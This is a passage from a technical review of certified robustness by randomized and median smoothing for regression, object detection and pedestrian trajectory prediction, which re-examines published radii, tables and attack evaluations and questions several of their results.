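| 0.50 | 0.059 | 0.156 | 0.000 | 84° |
| 0.75 | 0.064 | 0.207 | 0.000 | 117° |

At σ = 0.06, where the network still works, α-smoothing has the largest radius. Adding the gradient seems to reduce the radius there. A correct calculation could not give this result, because both versions used the same confidence interval for V and an extra constraint can only rule functions out. The likely cause is a poor gradient estimate or a numerical error.

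At σ = 0.75 the outputs vary more than angles drawn uniformly at random, whose standard deviation is 104°. α-smoothing certifies nothing at this noise level because too few outputs are within 10° of the base prediction, though Zhang and Frank present this as a weakness of counting acceptable outputs. The gradient certificate gives a large radius because the average of these scattered angles changes slowly with the input.

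That average would be a poor prediction. Angles between −180° and 180° with a standard deviation of 117° must have an average between −137° and 137°, so the average would be off by more than 10° for every digit turned by more than 147°. Yet at σ = 0.75 the paper reports predictions that are within 10° of the truth and certified to radius 0.15 for 95% of images, compared with 39% for α-smoothing and 2% for variance alone.

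The paper adds two other versions of certified accuracy for regression. Conditional certified accuracy is the share of correct predictions among the images certified to a given radius, and certified mean error is the average error on those images. At radius 0.15, the certified mean error is 3.90°, lower than the base network's average error on clean images. These scores probably describe the base network's clean predictions or a circular average, rather than the plain average that the certificate covers.

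Conditional scores are also a weak measure of a method that certifies few images. At radius 0.25, for example, variance alone has a conditional accuracy of 100%, but this is based on a single image.

Zhang and Frank also attacked the smoothed model at σ = 0.5, using gradient steps to look for the smallest perturbation that moved its output by more than 10°. For 18 of the 100 images, they found none with a norm up to 5. For the other 82, the successful perturbation was on average 3.4 times as long as the certified radius. In two cases it was shorter than the certified radius, and the radii were 1.5 and 2.6 times too large.

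They attribute the two failures to sampling error, since 95% confidence intervals can fail in 5% of cases. But the typical certificate has a safety margin of more than three, and 10,000 samples determine the radius to within a few per cent, so an unlucky sample is unlikely to make it 2.6 times too large. The attack also measured a different output from the certified one, which may have caused the failures. It averaged the angles around the circle, which gives 180° for 175° and −175°, while their plain average is 0°. The check therefore doesn't test the certified quantity directly, so the 98 successes are weaker evidence than they appear.

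### Ages from faces

The second image experiment avoids that problem because it predicts age, which does not wrap around. The base model is MiVOLO-v2, an existing network that estimates age from a face. Zhang and Frank applied it to 100 UTKFace images, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with a tolerance of 6 years and 5,000 samples. The model's mean error on these images without noise is 6.73 years, already more than the tolerance.

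| σ | Variance | Variance and gradient | α-smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.095 | 0.126 | 0.097 |
| 0.12 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.396 | 0.617 | 0.147 |
| 0.50 | 1.054 | 1.520 | 0.526 |
| 0.75 | 1.651 | 2.152 | 0.817 |

All three methods give their largest radii at the heaviest noise, where the standard deviation is three quarters of a pixel's full range. The variance-only radius of 1.651 implies that the predicted ages for noisy copies of one face differ by well under a year, less than at σ = 0.06. A network that gave every face the same age would produce the same pattern, and its true radius would be unlimited. The paper's plot of error against noise shows that the smoothed predictions get worse as σ grows, so the radius of 2.152 should be read together with that loss of accuracy.

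The gap between 2.152 and 0.817 comes mostly from where each method centres its range. At σ = 0.75, α-smoothing gives a radius of zero on 59 of the 100 images. The noisy predictions for a face lie so close together that, on these images, they are probably more than 6 years from f(x), the centre of the accepted range. On the other 41 images, α-smoothing has a mean radius of about 1.99, and on 24 images it gives a larger radius than the new certificate.

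Zhang and Frank are right that a range around f(x) gives little information about the deployed model in such cases. But re-centring the range with a separate sample, as described earlier, solves this problem without variances or gradients. With 5,000 samples and 90% confidence, the percentile bound would certify a radius of 2.43 for any face whose noisy predictions all lie within 6 years of their median.

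The comparison also uses 0.9 for two different probabilities. In the new method, 0.9 is the confidence that the estimates of V and G are good enough. In α-smoothing, it is P, the probability that the trimmed mean is acceptable on each query. The mismatch has little effect on the results, because with t = 0.49 and the 500 outputs assumed per prediction, requiring P = 0.9 lowers the radius by less than 0.1σ.

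The gain from adding the gradient (1.651 to 2.152) is harder to explain. With 5,000 samples and an average prediction of 35 years, the printed estimator gives G² a standard error of roughly 70, although the variance implies that G² is at most about 1. A confidence interval that wide could not improve on the variance-only radius. Either the experiments subtracted the average output first, which the paper does not mention, or part of the gain is a numerical error.

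## Boxes, trajectories and other outputs with several parts

An object detector returns several numbers for each box, and a model that predicts a pedestrian's path returns a sequence of positions. The simplest way to certify such an output is to take the median of each number separately and apply the percentile bound to it. If the bound guarantees that each median stays in its interval for every perturbation of norm below r, then all the medians stay in their intervals at once.

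### One interval per coordinate

This certificate is valid but loose. An attacker must choose one perturbation for all the coordinates, whereas the intervals allow a different worst perturbation for each. Suppose a model has 24 outputs, each behaving like the nearly linear regressor but with its steepest direction perpendicular to all the others. A perturbation of norm 0.25 can move one output by 2, or several outputs by less, but the ℓ2 length of the total change never exceeds 2. The separate intervals allow every output to move by 2 at once, for a total change of 2√24 ≈ 9.8.

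Each limit also comes from a random sample, and the chance that at least one limit is wrong can be as large as the sum of their failure probabilities. The 24 outputs have 48 limits, so to keep the total at 0.001, each limit may fail with a probability of only about 0.00002. With 10,000 samples, this stricter requirement raises the upper limit for the nearly linear regressor at r = 0.25 only slightly, from 52.10 to 52.13.

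The medians can also combine into an output that the base model never gives. Suppose a detector returns three boxes equally often, with left and right sides at 10 and 90, 40 and 60, and 50 and 100. The median left side is 40 and the median right side is 90, but the detector never returns a box from 40 to 90. Chiang and colleagues write that percentile smoothing always returns an output that the base function can produce, but this is true only of each side separately, not of the whole box.

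### Turning a list of boxes into a vector

A detector returns a list of boxes whose length and order can change from one noisy copy to the next. It usually proposes far more boxes than there are objects. A step called non-maximum suppression discards those with a low objectness score (the detector's confidence that the box contains something), keeps the box with the highest score, removes others that overlap it heavily, and repeats. Chiang and colleagues treat this whole pipeline as a black box and convert its final list into a fixed set of numbers:

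1. Describe each box by five numbers, which are the positions of its four sides and a number for its class.
2. Divide the boxes into bins by class, by location on a 3 × 3 grid, or by both.
3. Sort the boxes within each bin, either by objectness or by location.
4. Fill the unused places in each bin with infinity.

Without bins, a dog that the detector finds in only some noisy copies would shift the position of every later box in the list. The third number in the list might then describe a car in one copy and a dog in the next, so its percentiles would be far apart. With one bin per class, cars and dogs are in separate lists, so detecting the dog cannot shift the car boxes.

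The percentile bound then gives a lower and an upper limit for each number. A class is certified only if its two limits are equal. For the sides, Chiang and colleagues check all 16 boxes that the limits can form and take the one that overlaps the true box least. They measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box counts as certifiably correct if its worst IoU is above 0.5.

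For example, suppose the median box matches a true box of 100 × 100 pixels exactly, and each side can move by up to 10 pixels. In the worst case, all four sides move inwards, leaving an 80 × 80 box and an IoU of 0.64. If attacks could only shift the whole box sideways, the IoU could fall only to 90/110, or about 0.82.

### The 2020 test on MS-COCO

Chiang and colleagues tested this on YOLOv3, a widely used detector, with the 5,000 test images of MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They certified a radius of 0.36 with σ = 0.25 and 2,000 noisy copies per image. A perturbation of that norm, spread evenly over a 640 × 480 colour image, changes each value by less than a tenth of a brightness level.

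Each limit holds with 99.999% confidence, so the ten limits for a box are all correct with a probability of at least 99.99%. At these settings, the limits are roughly the 100th and the 1,900th of the 2,000 sorted outputs. If the detector misses a box on more than about 5% of noisy copies, the upper limit is therefore infinite and the box gets no certificate.

Detection benchmarks use average precision (AP), which is precision averaged over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Certified AP is a lower bound on the AP under any attack within the radius.

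| Sorting | Bins | Denoiser | AP | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original YOLOv3 | – | – | 48.66% | – |
| Objectness | None | Yes | 17.60% | 1.24% |
| Location | None | Yes | 21.51% | 1.24% |
| Location | Class | Yes | 29.75% | 3.32% |
| Location | Class and location | Yes | 32.04% | 4.18% |
| Location | Class and location | No | 9.49% | 0.44% |

Even the best version loses a third of the original AP before any attack, and its certified AP is only 4.18%. The denoiser matters most, because YOLOv3 was not trained on noisy images. Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN had a higher original AP, but their certified APs were 1.67% and 1.54%.

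Certified AP is much lower than certified precision. When the smoothed detector kept only boxes with an objectness score above 0.8, its certified precision was 29.73% and its certified recall was 11.44%, compared with 91.93% and 20.87% without an attack. The recall figures show that more than half of the objects it found were still certifiably correct. Precision fell further because the calculation divides by the largest number of boxes an attack could produce, which was about 70% more than the detector returned.

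The guarantees also weaken quickly as the radius grows. On 500 images at the same objectness threshold, certified precision fell from 63% at radius 0.1 to 16% at radius 0.5, and certified recall fell from 13.5% to 6.8%.

Chiang and colleagues then attacked the smoothed detector with Dense Adversary Generation, an existing attack on a detector's classification stage. It lowered recall by only 1.1%, and they concluded that their bound is probably quite loose. The bound is loose for the reasons above, but this attack is poor evidence of how loose. It took 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies, but Salman and colleagues found that attacks on smoothed classifiers kept getting stronger up to about 128 copies.

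### Certified detectors since 2020

Most later work certifies something easier or different. *DetectorGuard* (2021) and *ObjectSeeker* (2022) defend against an attacker who hides an object by changing the pixels within a small patch, by any amount, anywhere in the picture. *DetectorGuard* loses less than 1% of AP on clean MS-COCO images, compared with more than 10% for median smoothing. *ObjectSeeker* also guarantees a minimum IoU with the true box. *COMMIT* (2024) does use median smoothing, but applies it to the confidence of detectors that combine a camera with a laser scanner, and certifies them against rotations and shifts of the scene.

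Formal verification of detectors has so far covered only small problems. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) describes two efforts from 2025. VerifIoU bounds the worst IoU for single-object detectors, and Nirala and Sarkar certified a modified YOLOv2 against ℓ∞ perturbations for finding runways in 128 × 128 crops. Lébé and colleagues write that such methods cannot yet handle large detectors and datasets, and that certified detection as a whole is "still at an early stage". None of these scores can be compared directly with the 4.18%, because the attacks or tasks differ.

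Their own detectors have layers that limit how much a change in the input can grow as it passes through the network. On runway images, an attack of norm 1 reduced the AP of a standard detector from 96.5% to 16.0%, and the AP of a constrained version from 88.8% to 67.1%. These figures apply only to the attacks tested. The final layers that place the boxes are unconstrained, so the design limits how much the class scores can change but not how far a box can move.

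### The centre of the noisy outputs

Separate limits for each coordinate make little sense for outputs such as sets, images or sentences. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) requires only a distance d between any two outputs, which for boxes could be 1 − IoU. The smoothed model g returns the centre of the smallest ball in output space that contains at least half of the outputs for noisy copies of the input.

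The guarantee bounds how far this centre can move under a perturbation δ of norm up to r:

1. Measure the distance from g(x) to each noisy output at x. Choose R so that slightly more than a share Φ(r/σ) of these distances are at most R.
2. Whether an output lies within R of g(x) is a yes-or-no question, so the speed limit on Gaussian averages applies. More than half of the noisy outputs at x + δ are therefore still within R of g(x).
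3. The smallest ball that holds half of the noisy outputs at x + δ has a radius of at most R, because the ball around g(x) already holds that many.
4. Together the two balls hold more than 100% of the noisy outputs at x + δ, so they have some output y in common.

By the triangle inequality,

d( g(x), g(x + δ) ) ≤ d( g(x), y ) + d( y, g(x + δ) ) ≤ R + R = 2R.

Center smoothing gives only one certificate, so failure probabilities do not add up over coordinates. But its bound is looser because R measures the whole spread of the noisy outputs, including movement that no attacker could cause. For the nearly linear regressor with σ = r = 0.25, R is 2.8, so center smoothing bounds the change in output by 5.6, compared with 2 for the percentile bound. For the model with 24 such outputs, the center smoothing bound is about 22, compared with 9.8 for the separate intervals.

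Center smoothing does better than separate votes when every noisy output is nearly right but the errors fall in different places. Suppose a model labels each pixel of an image as road or not road, and every noisy output gets a random 10% of the pixels wrong. As with the watermark bits, separate votes guarantee nothing beyond a radius of 1.28σ. But every output differs from the correct labelling on exactly 10% of pixels, so R is 10% and center smoothing guarantees that at most 20% of the labels change, even at larger radii. Kumar and Goldstein point out that when earlier work certified each pixel separately, the accumulated uncertainty often left some pixels of a large image without a definite label.

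Finding the smallest ball exactly is NP-complete for a general distance. Kumar and Goldstein instead return the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. This is always an output of the base model, unlike a median taken separately for each side of a box. The ball around it can have up to twice the radius of the smallest one, which raises the bound on the output's change from 2R to 3R. In the road example, any two noisy outputs differ on about 18% of pixels, so the bound rises from 20% to 54%.

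The procedure checks the chosen centre on fresh noisy copies and abstains if too few of their outputs fall within its ball. It then estimates R from another sample. The distance only has to satisfy the triangle inequality approximately, but the approximation increases the factor on R further. For a measure of how similar two images look to people, the guarantee becomes 10R.

In one experiment, Kumar and Goldstein used an existing face detector, MTCNN, on 50 photographs from the CelebA collection. They tested radii from 0.1 to 0.5, with σ set to half the radius. The median certified distance stayed below 0.2 throughout, so for a typical image the box under attack must still have an IoU of at least 0.8 with the smoothed detector's box on the clean image. The certificate does not compare either box with the true one.

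That is a much stronger result than Chiang and colleagues' 4.18%, but the task is much easier, with one prominent face in most pictures. With the settings used, R is about the fifth largest of 10,000 sampled distances, so nearly every noisy box must have had an IoU of at least 0.93 with the centre. This requirement is so strict partly because the method allows cautiously for sampling error. With a binomial bound, like the one in CERTIFY, R could have been the 98.7th percentile of the distances instead of the 99.95th.

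### Certificates for predicted paths

Models for self-driving cars predict a path from a short record of past positions. An attacker or ordinary tracking errors could disturb that record. Eight past positions are only 16 numbers, so an ℓ2 certificate can cover changes large enough to matter. A perturbation of norm 0.73 m, spread evenly over eight positions, moves each by 26 cm.

In *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) applied both the mean and the median to each coordinate of a pedestrian's next 12 positions. For the mean, they used the smallest and largest values that the model predicted on its training data as the output range, and clipped later predictions to it. They removed some of the noise with a standard signal filter before each prediction. They used the resulting intervals to calculate a certified error, which is the largest distance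 from the true path that the bounds permit.

Many of these models return several possible paths, since a pedestrian may turn either way. Bahari and colleagues certify the one closest to the true path. Researchers often score such models this way, but on the road the closest path can't be identified until the pedestrian has moved.

*TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies one yes-or-no test to the whole path instead of treating each coordinate separately. A prediction is safe if its average displacement error, the mean distance between predicted and true positions, is at most a threshold s. If a run on noisy input is safe with probability p, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), as for a two-class vote. The test applies either to the best of 20 predicted paths or to all of them (in practice, at least 99%).

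For one pedestrian outside a hotel, with σ = 0.3 m and all predictions required to be safe, the radii in metres were:

| Model | s = 2 m | s = 3 m | s = 4 m | s = 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MID | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AgentFormer | none | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| MemoNet | none | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The value 0.73 recurs because it is the largest that can be certified with 1,000 samples at this noise level. The thresholds are easy to meet, because the best of 20 predictions from these models is typically within 0.3 m of the true path.

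The guarantee is weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues define robustness by letting the attacker move the records of the pedestrian and every neighbour by up to r each, but their theorem limits the length of all these changes together. With three neighbours, a radius of 0.73 m therefore covers changes of only 0.37 m per person.

The theorem also guarantees only that most noisy predictions stay safe. The procedure returns a single path, chosen from the sampled predictions by clustering, and the theorem doesn't bound how far an attack can move that path. Center smoothing would give a bound for the returned path, though a looser one. It returns the centre of the smallest ball that holds half of the noisy predictions. If more than half of the predictions are within s of the true path, this ball has a radius of at most s and overlaps the ball of radius s around the true path, so its centre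 is within 2s of the true path.

### Trajectory prediction under tested attacks

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, from March 2026, reports measured errors rather than certificates. Its authors believed they were the first to apply smoothing to trajectory prediction, but Bahari and colleagues had done so two years earlier. The paper tests the models Trajectron++ and ADAPT on left turns in a driving simulator (L-GAP) and on recordings from German roundabouts (rounD).

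The attacker is a driver whose past movements mislead the model. A gradient search adjusts the vehicle's control inputs, such as its acceleration, so that the altered path remains physically possible. It tries to maximise the average displacement error while keeping the change within 0.25, 0.5 or 1 m. The smoothed model averages 20 noisy runs, with the noise added either to the recorded positions or to the control inputs. The table gives the average displacement error in metres, using for each model the kind of noise at σ = 0.25 m that worked consistently:

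| Model and data | Noise added to | No attack | 0.25 m | 0.5 m | 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | None | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 2.06 |
| | Positions | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 2.02 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | None | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.26 | 2.95 |
| | Controls | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | None | 0.12 | 4.99 | 5.56 | 6.34 |
| | Positions | 0.34 | 1.41 | 1.61 | 2.71 |
| ADAPT, rounD | None | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
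| | Controls | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The gains range from negligible to large. Training Trajectron++ with noise on the controls further reduced its error on rounD under attack, to between 0.49 and 1.10 m. But the wrong kind of noise can increase the error. Without that training, control noise at σ = 1 m raised the model's error on rounD from 4.99 to 10.60 m under the weakest attack.

Twenty noisy runs are also too few for a useful certificate. Even if all 20 predictions were identical, the percentile bound for a single coordinate could cover a perturbation of at most 0.12 m at σ = 0.25 m and α = 0.001.

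The attacks seem to have been weak against the smoothed models. An attacker allowed to change the path by 1 m can always make a smaller change, so a good attack should never do less damage when the limit is larger. But the smoothed ADAPT model's error on L-GAP falls from 1.56 to 1.43 m when the limit doubles. With position noise at σ = 1 m, the same model's error is 6.58 m without an attack and 5.72 m under the strongest one. An attack built specifically against the average of the noisy runs might do considerably more damage.
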